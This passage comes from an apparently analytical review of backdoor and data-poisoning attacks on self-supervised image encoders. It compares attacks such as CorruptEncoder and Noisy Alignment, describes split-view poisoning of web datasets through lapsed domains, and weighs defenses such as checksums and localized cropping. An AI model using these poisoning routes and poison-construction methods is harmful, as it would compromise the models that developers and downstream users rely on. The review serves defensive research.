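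Xue and Lou's explanation is that a finished encoder already places similar cats close together, while their attack shapes the feature space from the start. This explanation fits the result, which resembles Saha and colleagues' ImageNet-1k test, where Rottweiler poisons moved many pictures towards other dogs. But the comparison covers only one category, and the two attacks differ in more than their starting point. The mistaken categories are also unclear, because neither "house cat" nor "alley cat" is on the list of ImageNet cats that Saha and colleagues poisoned. And an attacker who can use one picture from the internet can usually find three, which was enough to make BadEncoder work in the truck test.

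### What the attacker pays for the saving

Both attacks need hundreds fewer target pictures because the attacker controls the training. Someone who leaves poisoned images for a crawler can't add a term to the developer's loss or make the software compare an egret with a terrier, so the success with one terrier doesn't show that a poisoner could manage with fewer Rottweilers. Some poisoning attacks do work from a set of reference images without controlling the training, but *Noisy Alignment* found that success on CIFAR-10 leveled off only at about 1,000 images.

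An attacker who controls the encoder must also persuade somebody to use it. Jia and colleagues note that their attack works only on customers who get an encoder from an untrusted source. By contrast, poisoned images in a web crawl can reach the encoder of a developer everybody trusts.

Several newer attacks make the same exchange. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (CVPR 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) replace BadEncoder's white square with a slight change of color. Their attacker retrains a clean encoder and has "a few images from the Internet" of the target category. The success rate averages 99.1% over six combinations of training and downstream collections. On CIFAR-10, their attack succeeds practically 100% of the time, compared with 33% to 53% for Saha and colleagues' attack, but they acknowledge that the two assume different attackers.

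In *DSBA*, Wang, Hasan and colleagues (2026) specify three to five reference images for each target category, with more when the images vary more. The attacker is the provider, which trains both the encoder and a second network that makes a separate faint trigger for every picture. Success rates range from 93% to 99.7%. In one test, the rate fell from 99.7% to 51% when they removed the loss term that pulls pictures with the trigger towards the reference images and keeps clean features in place.

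*FIDA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) attacks face encoders. The attacker again starts with a few reference images and a clean encoder, which the attacker retrains. The trigger is a change to the face itself, such as different eyebrows or makeup. In *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), the attacker also alters the encoder before releasing it, but aims to keep the backdoor hidden until a user retrains the encoder for another task.

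An attacker who controls the training can manage with few pictures, but still has to choose a target. The attacker in *DSBA* chooses reference images for each pair of downstream task and target category, and the one in *FIDA* needs pictures of the attribute that a later classifier should predict, although both supposedly know nothing about the downstream tasks. Because each target needs so few pictures, an attacker can at least guess several targets. Jia and colleagues planted triggers for airplanes, horses and trucks in the same encoder, with one reference image for each, and all three worked at least 99.7% of the time.

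## Getting chosen images into a web crawl

An attacker who can't change the training has to get poisoned images into the collection, and most studies skip this step. Saha and colleagues imagine attackers who post poisoned images on the web for scraping programs to find, but in their experiments they put the images straight into ImageNet-100. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed that an outsider could get altered data into several large image collections that other people train on by buying a few lapsed web domains.

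### Collections that consist of addresses

Publishers release many large image collections as lists of web addresses, usually with a caption for each, and users download the pictures from the original websites. Publishers do this because storing billions of pictures is expensive and distributing other people's pictures raises copyright and privacy problems. LAION-5B, one of the best-known lists, has five billion addresses with captions.

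The pictures at the listed addresses can change after the list is published. A site's owner may replace a picture or stop paying for the domain name. Once the domain lapses, anyone can buy it and serve whatever they like at the old addresses. Someone who downloads the collection a year after its release may therefore get pictures that the publisher never saw. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits these changes split-view poisoning.

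They measured how much of each of ten such collections an attacker could have taken over. In 2022 they looked up every domain on the lists and checked which of the lapsed ones were for sale. The table gives their results for seven of the ten, and its last column converts the share of each collection that $1,000 would buy into a number of pictures.

| List | Released | Addresses | On lapsed domains | Controllable for $1,000 | Pictures |
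|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 million | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | 232,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | 204,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | 14,400 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | 2,600 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 million | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | 610 |
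| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 million | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | 190 |

In their text, Carlini and colleagues say $1,000 could buy 0.02% to 0.79% of a dataset. This doesn't match their table, but the difference hardly matters for the argument. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 pictures.

Older lists tend to have more lapsed domains, but new ones can have them too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it came out, 0.1% of its pictures were already on lapsed domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000.

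On every list in the table except the two smallest, FaceScrub and PubFig, the share is well below the 0.5% that Saha and colleagues used. Their attack on ImageNet-100 stopped working at 0.05%, which was only 65 pictures there but would be 204,000 in LAION-400M. $1,000 is plenty if an attack depends on the number of poisoned pictures, but probably too little if it depends on the poison rate.

### What the researchers did with the domains

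To find out whether people still downloaded these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains from each list and logged the requests for a year. They poisoned nothing and answered every request for a picture with a "not found" error. A notice on each site explained the study and offered to return the domain to anyone who had let it lapse by accident.

From the logs, the researchers counted at least 10 downloads of LAION-400M and at least 29 of CC-3M each month. In all, they found more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. People rarely downloaded the billion-picture lists whole and more often took subsets.

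They also looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack. In CC-3M, only one domain had changed both its owner and its pictures, and the new owner was serving advertisements. They found nothing suspicious in LAION-400M, but this is only mildly reassuring. About 183 million of its pictures had changed by August 2022, and the researchers examined a sample of only a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains with at least one changed picture.

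For the one test that involved training, the researchers altered pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the collection, choosing ones hosted on domains that could be bought for a total of $1,000. In 60% of cases, the attack made the model assign one chosen picture to a wrong category that the researchers had picked. The share of pictures replaced is 2,000 times lower than the 0.5% used in the backdoor attack, but the two are hard to compare because a backdoor has to work on any picture with the trigger, and this attack had to work on only one picture. The model also learned from captions, so the results are weak evidence about an encoder trained on images alone.

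Carlini and colleagues describe an attack on Wikipedia in the same study. Vandalism there usually disappears within minutes, but Wikipedia also publishes regular snapshots of all its articles, and a bad edit made just before a snapshot stays in it permanently. They estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of the English articles in a snapshot, though they doubted that anyone would reach that share in practice. The attack mainly threatens language models, which train on the text. It matters less for image encoders, although some of the image lists include many addresses from Wikipedia articles.

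### Checksums and what they cost

The main protection that Carlini and colleagues proposed is a checksum, or cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if practically anything in the file does. The publisher computes the code for each picture when making the list. The user's software later computes it again and discards the picture if the codes differ.

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten collections about the problem, and six collections now come with checksums: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. COYO-700M, which isn't among the six, has codes that tolerate small changes to a picture, but an attacker can craft a different picture to match such a code. Three more collections came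 out after the first version of the study, all without checksums.

Publishing the codes helps only if download programs check them. PubFig and FaceScrub included the codes before the study, but almost none of the download programs checked them.

Checking pictures against their original codes can also reject harmless ones, because websites often resize or recompress pictures. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their codes. A user who ran the check would have lost the other 1.8 million, most or all of them probably harmless, so users have a strong incentive to leave it off.

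A checksum also proves only that a picture has not changed since the publisher first saw it. If an attacker posted a poisoned picture before the publisher made the list, its checksum is valid, and the check protects it from later changes.

### Choosing the picture at an address

Whoever controls an address can serve any picture there. An attacker who took over 204,000 addresses in LAION-400M could put a Rottweiler with the trigger at every one of them. Unlike the search that Xue and Lou calculated, Carlini and colleagues' route wouldn't require the attacker to find any Rottweilers in the collection. Purity could be 100% if the attacker had enough suitable photographs.

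Captions limit which images an attacker can use only if the training uses captions. The caption is part of the published list, and the owner of the address can't change it. For their test, Carlini and colleagues therefore chose target categories that already appeared in the captions of pictures they could have controlled. An encoder trained on images alone never receives the caption, so a picture of a Rottweiler works just as well at an address listed as "modern kitchen" as at one listed as "Rottweiler".

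Coverage is harder to predict. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one picture in 10,000 on the LAION-400M list shows a Rottweiler. The list would then have about 40,800 clean Rottweiler pictures, and adding 204,000 poisoned ones would bring coverage to 83% at a poison rate of only 0.05%. For a common category such as "person", the same number of poisoned pictures would barely raise coverage. No experiment so far has combined such high coverage with such a low poison rate.

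Filters limit an attacker's choice of picture if they run after the download. According to *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, the makers of LAION used CLIP to keep only pictures that matched their captions. They ran this filter when they built the list, so it doesn't stop anyone from changing a picture later. A developer who ran the same filter on the downloaded pictures would probably discard a picture of a Rottweiler captioned "modern kitchen". The same paper proposes a detector that screens pictures for known kinds of tampering before training, so it would also check the downloaded version.

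### Posting pictures and sharing copies

An attacker can also post poisoned images in public and wait for a crawler to collect them, or offer an altered copy of a dataset. Wang and colleagues point out that people share unofficial copies of datasets because official downloads of large ones can be slow and some datasets require permission.

| Route | Effect on the collection | Who picks the category | Evidence for image-only training |
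|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over listed addresses | New pictures replace listed ones | The attacker, freely when training ignores captions | None: the one training test used captions |
| Posting in public | New pictures join the collection | The attacker picks what to post, and the developer's selection decides what gets in | Many tests with poisons placed directly in a small dataset, none with posted pictures |
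| Sharing an altered copy | Existing pictures receive the trigger | The attacker, among the categories already present and only if able to recognize them | Simulations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, none with a copy that someone downloaded |

An altered copy of the dataset gives the attacker the most control over coverage, but the developer has to download it. A company that trains on posts from its own social network has no reason to download pictures from an outside source.

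Posting pictures online takes the fewest resources, since the attacker needs no domains and no copy of the data. But it also gives the attacker the least control, because they can't tell how many of the pictures will end up in training. Saha and colleagues add that groups of attackers could work together to post more.

### How developers gather pictures for image-only training

When Saha and colleagues wrote about posting poisoned images, they had in mind SEER, an encoder trained on a billion random pictures in *Self-supervised Pretraining of Visual Features in the Wild* (Goyal, Caron and colleagues, 2021). *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022) describes these pictures as a completely random subset of public Instagram images, with no filtering or curation. If poisoned images had made up 0.5% of the public images, they would therefore have made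 up about 0.5% of the training set.

Developers have since moved away from random sets, because curated ones make better encoders. In short training runs reported in *DINOv3*, an encoder trained on raw Instagram pictures identified plant and animal species with 70.1% accuracy, while one trained on the curated mixture reached 87.0%. Curation also determines which poisoned images enter the training set.

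#### Selection by likeness

In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) started from stored copies of crawled web pages to collect pictures for the encoder of the same name. They extracted the pictures' addresses, discarded unsafe or restricted ones and downloaded the pictures at the rest, so here too a picture could change between the crawl and the download. After removing duplicates and pornography and blurring faces, they had 1.2 billion pictures.

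A web picture then had to resemble a picture in one of several trusted datasets, including ImageNet and a collection of landmark photos. An existing encoder turned every picture into a feature vector. For each picture in a large trusted dataset, the software typically picked the four web pictures with the most similar features. For small trusted datasets, it grouped the web pictures into clusters and sampled from the cluster that matched each trusted picture. The final collection, LVD-142M, has 142 million images.

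This selection favors an attacker who targets a category in the trusted datasets, because a picture of a Rottweiler is more likely to get in than one that resembles nothing in ImageNet. But it also limits how many poisoned pictures can get in. At four web pictures for each trusted one, a dataset with 1,300 Rottweiler pictures would bring in at most 5,200. Reaching 0.5% of LVD-142M with Rottweilers alone would take 710,000 poisoned pictures, and the trusted datasets would need about 180,000 Rottweiler pictures to bring them in. Oquab and colleagues also removed near-copies from the web pictures, so an attacker would gain little by posting the same photograph repeatedly.

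The trigger might prevent a poisoned picture from being selected. If a colored square moves the picture's features away from those of ordinary Rottweilers, a clean picture will take one of the four places instead. A fainter trigger would presumably have less effect, but nobody seems to have tested poisoned pictures against such a selection.

Developers still use this method. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) describes how the makers of an encoder called LingBot-Vision reduced a pool of about 2 billion web pictures to 161 million. They chose about five sixths of the 161 million because those pictures resembled ones in open datasets.

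#### Selection by balance

The pool for DINOv3 was about 17 billion pictures from public Instagram posts, all of which had passed the platform's usual moderation. Moderation aims to keep out harmful content, so a photo of a dog with a small colored square in one corner would probably pass.

To build the largest part of the training data, the developers grouped the pool into clusters of similar pictures, then grouped those clusters into broader ones, over five levels. They drew pictures evenly across this hierarchy so that common subjects, such as selfies and sunsets, wouldn't dominate. A picture was therefore more likely to be selected if it showed something rare on Instagram. The resulting set, LVD-1689M, has 1,689 million pictures, about a tenth of the pool. The developers also added pictures that resembled chosen datasets, much as in DINOv2, and some public datasets in their original form.

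One of those public datasets, ImageNet-1k, influences the encoder far more than its size suggests. *DINOv3* reports that a tenth of the training batches came from ImageNet-1k alone. Over a million training steps of 4,096 pictures each, the encoder was trained on every ImageNet-1k picture about 315 times. If the developers drew the other pictures evenly, each was used about twice. The roughly 1,300 clean Rottweiler pictures in ImageNet-1k would then account for as much training as nearly 190,000 from Instagram. An attacker who posted 10,000 poisoned Rottweiler pictures there would be badly outnumbered by those ImageNet-1k pictures alone, which a poison rate that counts each picture once would not reflect.

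Developers have also applied the method to lists of addresses. *SigLino* (2025) describes OpenLVD200M, a balanced set of 200 million pictures selected from 2.3 billion in LAION and another web collection, DFN. The developers used it to train an encoder to imitate existing ones, which is a different task from those in the backdoor experiments.

#### Selection by caption

Image-only training can still depend on captions if they determine which pictures are included. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained encoders on 2 billion pictures from MetaCLIP, a web collection selected by the words in the captions, using only the images. An attacker who posts a picture can also write a caption that helps it get into such a collection, and the training never compares the picture with its caption.

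*Xray-Visual Models* (2026) describes a similar arrangement on a larger scale. The developers gathered more than 10 billion pictures from public Facebook and Instagram posts, kept those with English text, and balanced them by captions and hashtags. The encoder first learns to fill in hidden parts of pictures (MAE), and Saha and colleagues' attack barely worked on this kind of training. Later training stages use the hashtags and captions.

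The lists that Carlini and colleagues studied are also still in use. *OneVision-Encoder* (2026) took pictures from LAION-400M and COYO-700M, removed duplicates and sorted the rest into two million clusters. It then trained the encoder to predict the clusters nearest to each picture. This step doesn't use the original captions, so a changed picture would get its training labels from what it now shows.

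#### What 0.5% would mean

The table applies the 0.5% rate from the ImageNet-100 experiments to the collections used for image-only training.

| Collection | What decides whether a picture gets in | Pictures | 0.5% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEER's set (2021) | Chance | 1 billion | 5 million |
| LVD-142M, for DINOv2 (2023) | Likeness to trusted datasets | 142 million | 710,000 |
| LVD-1689M, for DINOv3 (2025) | Balance between clusters | 1,689 million | 8.4 million |
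| MetaCLIP pictures without captions (2025) | Words in the caption | 2 billion | 10 million |
| LingBot-Vision's set (2026) | Mostly likeness to open datasets | 161 million | 800,000 |

Nobody appears to have tested a 0.5% poison rate, or any other, on an image-only collection of this size.

An attacker with a single target category could probably not poison 0.5% of a balanced collection. The DINOv3 developers had 25,000 clusters at the broadest level. If they had drawn equally from each, 0.5% of the collection would fill 125 clusters, but Rottweilers probably belong in only one or a few. If every picture in one cluster carried the trigger, the poison rate would be only 0.004%, or about 68,000 pictures.

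Filling most of a cluster would also be difficult. If poisoned and clean Rottweilers fall into the same cluster, the selection removes both at about the same rate, and coverage stays about what it was on Instagram. The attacker would have to post as many Rottweilers as everyone else combined to raise coverage to half. But if the trigger makes the poisoned images similar enough to form a small cluster of their own, drawing evenly across clusters would keep a larger share of them, which would help the attacker.

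## A few reference images pasted onto unrelated backgrounds

In Saha and colleagues' attack, every poison is a different photograph of the target category, so making 650 poisons takes 650 different photographs of Rottweilers. Zhang and colleagues' attack, CorruptEncoder (2022, with a revised account published at CVPR in 2024), needs only three. The attacker cuts the animal out of each photograph and pastes the cut-outs, each with a trigger, into hundreds of unrelated pictures. In the experiments, these backgrounds came from Places365, a collection of photographs of places. The background fills at least half of each finished poison.

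### The dog in one view, the trigger in the other

Contrastive learning trains an encoder to give two random crops of the same picture similar features. If one crop of a poisoned image shows a dog and the other shows the trigger, the encoder learns to give the dog and the trigger similar features.

This resembles the cropping explanation that Saha and colleagues dropped after a test in which only one view of each poison could contain the trigger. But in that test both views showed the dog, so the encoder could ignore the trigger. In a CorruptEncoder poison, the crop with the trigger may contain no dog, and the crop of the dog may contain almost no background. The encoder can then match the two only by treating the trigger as a sign of the dog. The background changes from poison to poison, so the encoder can't rely on a particular scene instead. Xue and Lou added terms to the loss to force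 a similar comparison, but CorruptEncoder needs only the developer's ordinary training.

Zhang and colleagues arrange the poisons to make this pairing as likely as possible. They assume two square crops with the same side *s*, placed at random, and maximize

$$p = \frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds$$

Here *p*₁ is the probability that one crop lies entirely within the object, *p*₂ is the probability that the other contains the whole trigger and no part of the object, and *S* is the side of the largest square that fits in the picture. The result depends on the sizes of the object, the trigger and the background, and on where the object and the trigger are. A larger background leaves more room for a crop with only the trigger, but it also makes a crop less likely to fall inside the object, so an intermediate size works best. In the experiments, the attack succeeded most often at the background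 size that the formula gives as best.

Even near its maximum, *p* is only about 2% for an object 200 pixels across and a 40-pixel trigger, or between 4% and 5% if either crop may be the one with the trigger. Over the 200 passes through the data in the main tests, each poison would produce the pairing about nine times, and 650 poisons would produce it nearly 6,000 times. These figures are rough because real cropping is less regular than the formula assumes.

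### Four downstream tasks

Zhang and colleagues added 650 poisoned images to ImageNet-100, a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and trained MoCo v2 encoders. They built linear classifiers for four tasks, with one target category in each. The three reference images came from that task's test pictures. For comparison, they ran the 2021 attack with 650 pictures of the target category.

| Downstream task | Target category | Clean encoder | 2021 attack | CorruptEncoder |
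|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 categories of the training collection | Greater Swiss Mountain dog | 0.4% | 5.5% | 96.2% |
| 100 other ImageNet categories | African hunting dog | 0.4% | 14.3% | 89.9% |
| Breeds of cats and dogs | Havanese | 1.5% | 4.6% | 72.1% |
| Kinds of flowers | Lotus | 0% | 1.0% | 89.0% |

The attack success rates are averages of three runs. Accuracy on clean pictures stayed within about one percentage point of a clean encoder's. With three more target categories on the second task, the attack succeeded 84.3% of the time for ski masks, 90.6% for Rottweilers and 99.4% for komondors, a breed of sheepdog. These rates varied much less than those in Saha and colleagues' tests.

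The comparison in the last two rows is a little unfair to the 2021 attack. The pet and flower collections may not have had 650 suitable pictures, so Zhang and colleagues duplicated the ones they had. But the gap is about as wide on the two ImageNet tasks, where the attack had enough pictures. CorruptEncoder's reference images came from the same collection as the user's pictures. A real attacker might have to use photographs from the web, which might work less well.

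The first two rows also differ in how many clean pictures of the target category the training collection already had. It had about 1,300 of Greater Swiss Mountain dogs, so the poisons made up a third of that category. It had no category for African hunting dogs, so nearly all the hunting dogs in it were presumably the attacker's. The attack worked in both cases. It also worked on hunting dogs, with success rates above 93%, when the encoders were trained on MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, or SUN397, a collection of pictures of places. The target category therefore doesn't have to be in the collection beforehand, although Dai and colleagues say that a later attack of the same kind needs it to be there. Two clean pictures for every poison didn't prevent the attack, but for a common category on the web the ratio could be thousands to one, which nobody has tried.

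### Choosing the three photographs

Like BadEncoder, CorruptEncoder depends on the downstream classifier recognizing the reference objects. If the classifier takes the attacker's cut-out Havanese for a Maltese, it will probably label pictures containing the trigger as Maltese too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack may fail if the three objects mostly show features that several categories share. The attack succeeded more often with more reference images, because the classifier was then more likely to recognize at least some of them.

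CorruptEncoder+, an improved version of the attack, adds a few more photographs of the target category. Some of the poisons join a reference image to one of these photographs instead of to a trigger, which pulls the reference image towards the rest of its category. On the pet task, with the total number of poisons unchanged, the success rate rose from 72.1% to 79.7% with one extra photograph, 93.6% with five, and 97.9% with ten.

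In one of these tests, only 260 of the 650 poisons, or 0.2% of the collection, carried the trigger. The attack succeeded 88.4% of the time, compared with 72.1% for the original version, which had the trigger on all 650. At least for the Havanese, the position of the reference images in the feature space mattered more than how often the trigger appeared.

### Cropping the two views close together

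If the attack depends on one crop containing the dog and the other containing the trigger, a developer can stop it by taking both crops from nearly the same place. Zhang and colleagues call this localized cropping. The software takes the first crop at random, enlarges its area by a fraction δ, and takes the second crop from inside the enlarged area, so the two crops tend to contain the same things.

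The table shows the results for the hunting dog.

| Training | Accuracy on clean pictures | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cropping | 61.2% | 89.9% |
| Localized cropping, δ = 0.1 | 55.7% | 0.8% |
| Localized cropping, δ = 0.2 | 56.3% | 0.9% |
| Localized cropping, δ = 0.3 | 58.5% | 17.1% |
| Localized cropping, δ = 0.5 | 61.0% | 84.1% |
| No random cropping | 31.1% | 2.0% |

At δ = 0.2 the defense removes the backdoor but lowers accuracy by about five points. Accuracy falls even without an attack, from 60.8% to 56.2% for a clean encoder. Looser settings recover the accuracy but no longer remove the backdoor. Few developers would accept a five-point loss to guard against poisons they have no reason to suspect.

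The table also supports the account of how the attack works. An encoder trained with localized cropping retains most of its performance but has no backdoor, as expected if the link forms between separate crops. An encoder trained without any cropping also resists the attack, but it performs so poorly that its resistance is weak evidence. Localized cropping may be less effective against the 2021 attack, which pastes the trigger onto the target-category picture itself, so that even two neighboring crops can both contain the dog and the trigger. Zhang and colleagues report results for localized cropping only against their own attacks.

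The developer could also use distillation, which copies the poisoned encoder's behavior into a new one using only clean pictures. Distilling with a clean fifth of the collection reduced the attack's success rate to 1.0% and left accuracy at 58.7%, better than localized cropping, but someone would have to confirm that those roughly 25,000 pictures were clean. Screening the collection for poisons worked less well. PatchSearch, a program that looks for small patches that behave like triggers, found 83.7% of the 2021 attack's poisons but only 37.1% of CorruptEncoder's. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the varied backgrounds.

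### PoisonedEncoder, with 50 reference images

*PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) had already used random cropping to link two pictures. In its main attack, the attacker chooses one picture, such as a photograph of a stop sign, and tries to make a later classifier call it a speed-limit sign without adding a trigger. Each poisoned image combines this picture with one of 50 reference images from the wrong category. At a poison rate of 1%, the attack succeeded in 40% to 100% of trials, depending on the training collection and the downstream task. Each rate comes from only ten trials.

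A short section at the end of the paper describes how to turn this into a backdoor. The attacker replaces the one chosen picture with 500 pictures from other categories, each with the trigger. Liu and colleagues trained encoders on CIFAR-10 with 500 such poisons and a tenth as many reference images (50 pictures of airplanes). The STL-10 classifier then labeled an average of 96.5% of pictures with the trigger as airplanes over ten runs. But the test covered only one target category, and the pictures measured 32 by 32 pixels.

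In tests of the main attack, it succeeded 100% of the time for most target categories, but only 56% for "monkey" and 11% for "dog". The downstream classifier correctly labeled only half of the ordinary pictures in those two categories. So with 50 reference images, as with three, the attack depends on whether the classifier recognizes them.

CorruptEncoder differs from PoisonedEncoder mainly in pasting only the cut-out object. PoisonedEncoder pastes the whole reference image, so the trigger may become linked to the background, such as the lawn behind a dog. With 50 reference images the backgrounds vary, but with three, the same backgrounds appear hundreds of times. When Zhang and colleagues gave both attacks the same three reference images, PoisonedEncoder succeeded 76.7%, 53.2%, 45.8% and 44.4% of the time on the four tasks in the table above, but only 7.3% of the time for Rottweilers. They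 attribute these uneven results to the repeated backgrounds.

### Noisy Alignment, with 650 again

*Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* keeps the pairing of crops but changes what surrounds the trigger. When the attacker uses the backdoor, the trigger will be on a photograph of, say, a panda, and the panda's features may outweigh the trigger's. Noisy Alignment therefore puts the trigger on ordinary photographs from other categories and joins each one to a reference image. A crop with the trigger then often includes part of the photograph's subject, and this trains the encoder to ignore that subject.

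The paper explains this with some geometry. Let *u* be the feature vector of a reference image, scaled to length 1, and *v* the vector of a picture with the trigger. Then *v* has a part of length α along *u* and a remainder *v*⊥ at right angles to it, and the similarity of the two pictures is

$$\cos(v,u) = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + \lVert v_\perp\rVert^2}}$$

Training can raise this similarity by increasing α or by shrinking the remainder, which contains whatever is left of the panda. The paper calls the second effect noise compression and argues that earlier poisoning attacks lack it. That doesn't follow from the formula alone, because the similarity depends only on the ratio of the two parts, so any attack that moves pictures with the trigger towards the target category must shrink the remainder relative to α.

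The measured success rates are better evidence. With about 650 poisoned images in ImageNet-100, Noisy Alignment had a success rate of 84.8% with MoCo v2, compared with 55.1% for CorruptEncoder+. The rates were 71.4% and 20.4% with BYOL, 97.1% and 26.1% with SimSiam, and 64.8% and 42.1% with SimCLR.

However, *Noisy Alignment* used as many reference images as poisons, so the attacker again needs about 650 pictures of the target category. It tested CorruptEncoder+ with only the few original reference images. Its advantage over CorruptEncoder+ may come from the panda pictures, from having many times more reference images, or from both. A fair test would give both attacks the same number of reference images.

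On CIFAR-10, adding pictures from other categories stopped helping the attack at about 200, while adding reference images kept helping up to about 1,000, so the attack is limited more by the supply of target-category pictures. The CIFAR-10 tests used 2,500 poisons among 50,000 pictures, which is 5%, ten times the 0.5% rate the paper states.

### Why the success rates disagree

Three papers tested PoisonedEncoder on ImageNet-100 and reported success rates of 1.0%, 38.1% and 76.7%. Their results for other attacks disagree almost as much. The table gives the success rates when the downstream classifier sorts pictures into the same 100 categories. Li and colleagues' own attack, in the third row, hides its trigger in the picture's frequencies.

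| Attack | Li and colleagues (SimCLR, 1% poisons) | Xue and Lou (BYOL, up to 1%) | Zhang and colleagues (MoCo v2, 0.5%) | *Noisy Alignment* (MoCo v2, 0.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 attack | 10.2% | 33.2% | 5.5% | 50.9% |
| PoisonedEncoder | 1.0% | 38.1% | 76.7% | not tested |
| Li and colleagues' attack | 20.4% | 42.1% | 28.8% | 1.1% |
| CorruptEncoder | not tested | not tested | 96.2% | 55.1% (improved version) |

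The 1.0% doesn't measure how well PoisonedEncoder works as a backdoor, because Li and colleagues ran the version that targets particular pictures and tested it on every picture with a trigger. They note that this version can't generalize that way. Guessing among 100 categories would give 1.0%, and their 11.1% on CIFAR-10 is close to the 10% that guessing among ten would give. Liu and colleagues used the backdoor version and got 96.5% after training on the same CIFAR-10 pictures.

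The other two figures are harder to reconcile. Xue and Lou used BYOL and trained the classifier on 1% of the labels, while Zhang and colleagues used MoCo v2 and 10% of the labels. Saha and colleagues found that more labels usually strengthen a backdoor, so the difference in labels could account for part of the gap. The target category could account for more, since PoisonedEncoder did badly on Rottweilers in another of Zhang and colleagues' tests. Judging by the number of reference images, Xue and Lou's success rate should be the higher of the two, but it is the lower. They list 1,270 target-category pictures for PoisonedEncoder, one for every poison, although the attack can reuse a few.

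There are also reasons to trust the 38.1% less. In Xue and Lou's table, PoisonedEncoder reduces accuracy on clean pictures from 64.9% to 48.1%, but Zhang and colleagues found no loss. Such a large drop from 1% of the pictures suggests that the encoders differed in some other way. Xue and Lou's accuracies for PoisonedEncoder on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 81.7% and 50.9%, also match Li and colleagues' BYOL results to the decimal, while the success rates beside them are far higher. It is unclear whether all the numbers in the row come from the same runs.

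The conflicting results for CorruptEncoder matter more here. *Noisy Alignment* tested the improved version with the original reference images, the same training method and the same poison rate, and got a 55.1% success rate, whereas Zhang and colleagues had reported 96.2% for the basic version. It also got 50.9% for the 2021 attack, compared with 5.5% in Zhang and colleagues' test and 9.3% in Saha and colleagues' own. *Noisy Alignment* used a larger trigger than Zhang and colleagues did, and its classifier used rescaled features, but neither change obviously explains why one attack did worse and the other did better.

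In each of these papers, the new attack has the highest average success rate on ImageNet-100, and the older attacks may have received less tuning. The competitor's rerun of CorruptEncoder is therefore the more cautious estimate. Even by that estimate, a handful of reference images can produce a working backdoor, but with BYOL or SimSiam the attack would fail on about three in four pictures.

### What three photographs can't replace

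An attacker who follows Zhang and colleagues needs only three photographs of the target category instead of hundreds. These are easy to find even for a rare dog breed, and outlining the dogs by hand takes minutes. The attacker also avoids the long search that Xue and Lou calculated. The method could help most with categories that have few public pictures, such as a hospital's scans, but none of the tests used medical pictures, and it isn't obvious what an attacker would cut out of a scan.

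In these experiments, the attacker still has to get hundreds of poisons into the collection. Noisy Alignment's success rate passed 50% at a poison rate of 0.2%, or about 250 pictures, and the strongest results for CorruptEncoder used 650. Attacking several targets takes more poisons. Zhang and colleagues planted three triggers for three categories in one encoder. *Noisy Alignment* planted four, with success rates of 92.7% and 94.3%, but used a full set of poisons for each category. When Liu and colleagues kept the total at 1% and divided it among three downstream tasks, their attack succeeded less often.

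The attacker still has to choose a target category. One choice can affect many users, since CorruptEncoder's hunting-dog trigger worked about 90% of the time on three sets of ImageNet categories that all included hunting dogs. The backgrounds are unrelated to the target category, but every poisoned image that carries the trigger also contains the target object. These attacks therefore don't show that pictures with nothing from that category could backdoor an encoder.

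For a web collection, copying makes the poisons easy to produce but repetitive. With three reference images, each cut-out dog would appear in nearly 237,000 of the 710,000 poisons needed to reach 0.5% of DINOv2's collection. The different backgrounds might get the poisons past a filter for near-copies like the one Oquab and colleagues used, or the repeated dogs might make them easier to detect. The published tests added the poisons directly to small, unfiltered collections, so they don't show which would happen.

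## Choosing poisons without labels: coherent groups and random mixtures

The pasting attacks still need a few pictures of the target category. Wang and colleagues drop this requirement. Their attacker shares an altered copy of an unlabeled collection without being able to name its categories. One example is CEM500K, a collection of 500,000 electron-microscope images of cells that anyone can copy but few people could sort into categories. Wang and colleagues call this attack a no-label backdoor and presented it as a poster at an ICLR 2024 workshop. Because they compare their methods with poisons chosen at random, their study is also the most direct test of mixed-category poisons so far.

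An attacker who can't name a category can't target one, so the success rate is defined differently here. For each category, the researchers took the trigger-carrying test pictures from all the other categories and computed the share that the classifier assigned to that category. They reported the highest share as the success rate.

They trained encoders on 90% of the training pictures in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, without labels, and linear classifiers on the other 10%, with labels. The attacker altered 6% of the encoder's pictures in CIFAR-10 (2,700) and 0.6% in ImageNet-100 (almost 700). Both numbers equal about 60% of one category, so a perfectly pure set of poisons would have a coverage of about 60%, slightly more than in Saha and colleagues' main test.

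### Grouping the pictures with K-means

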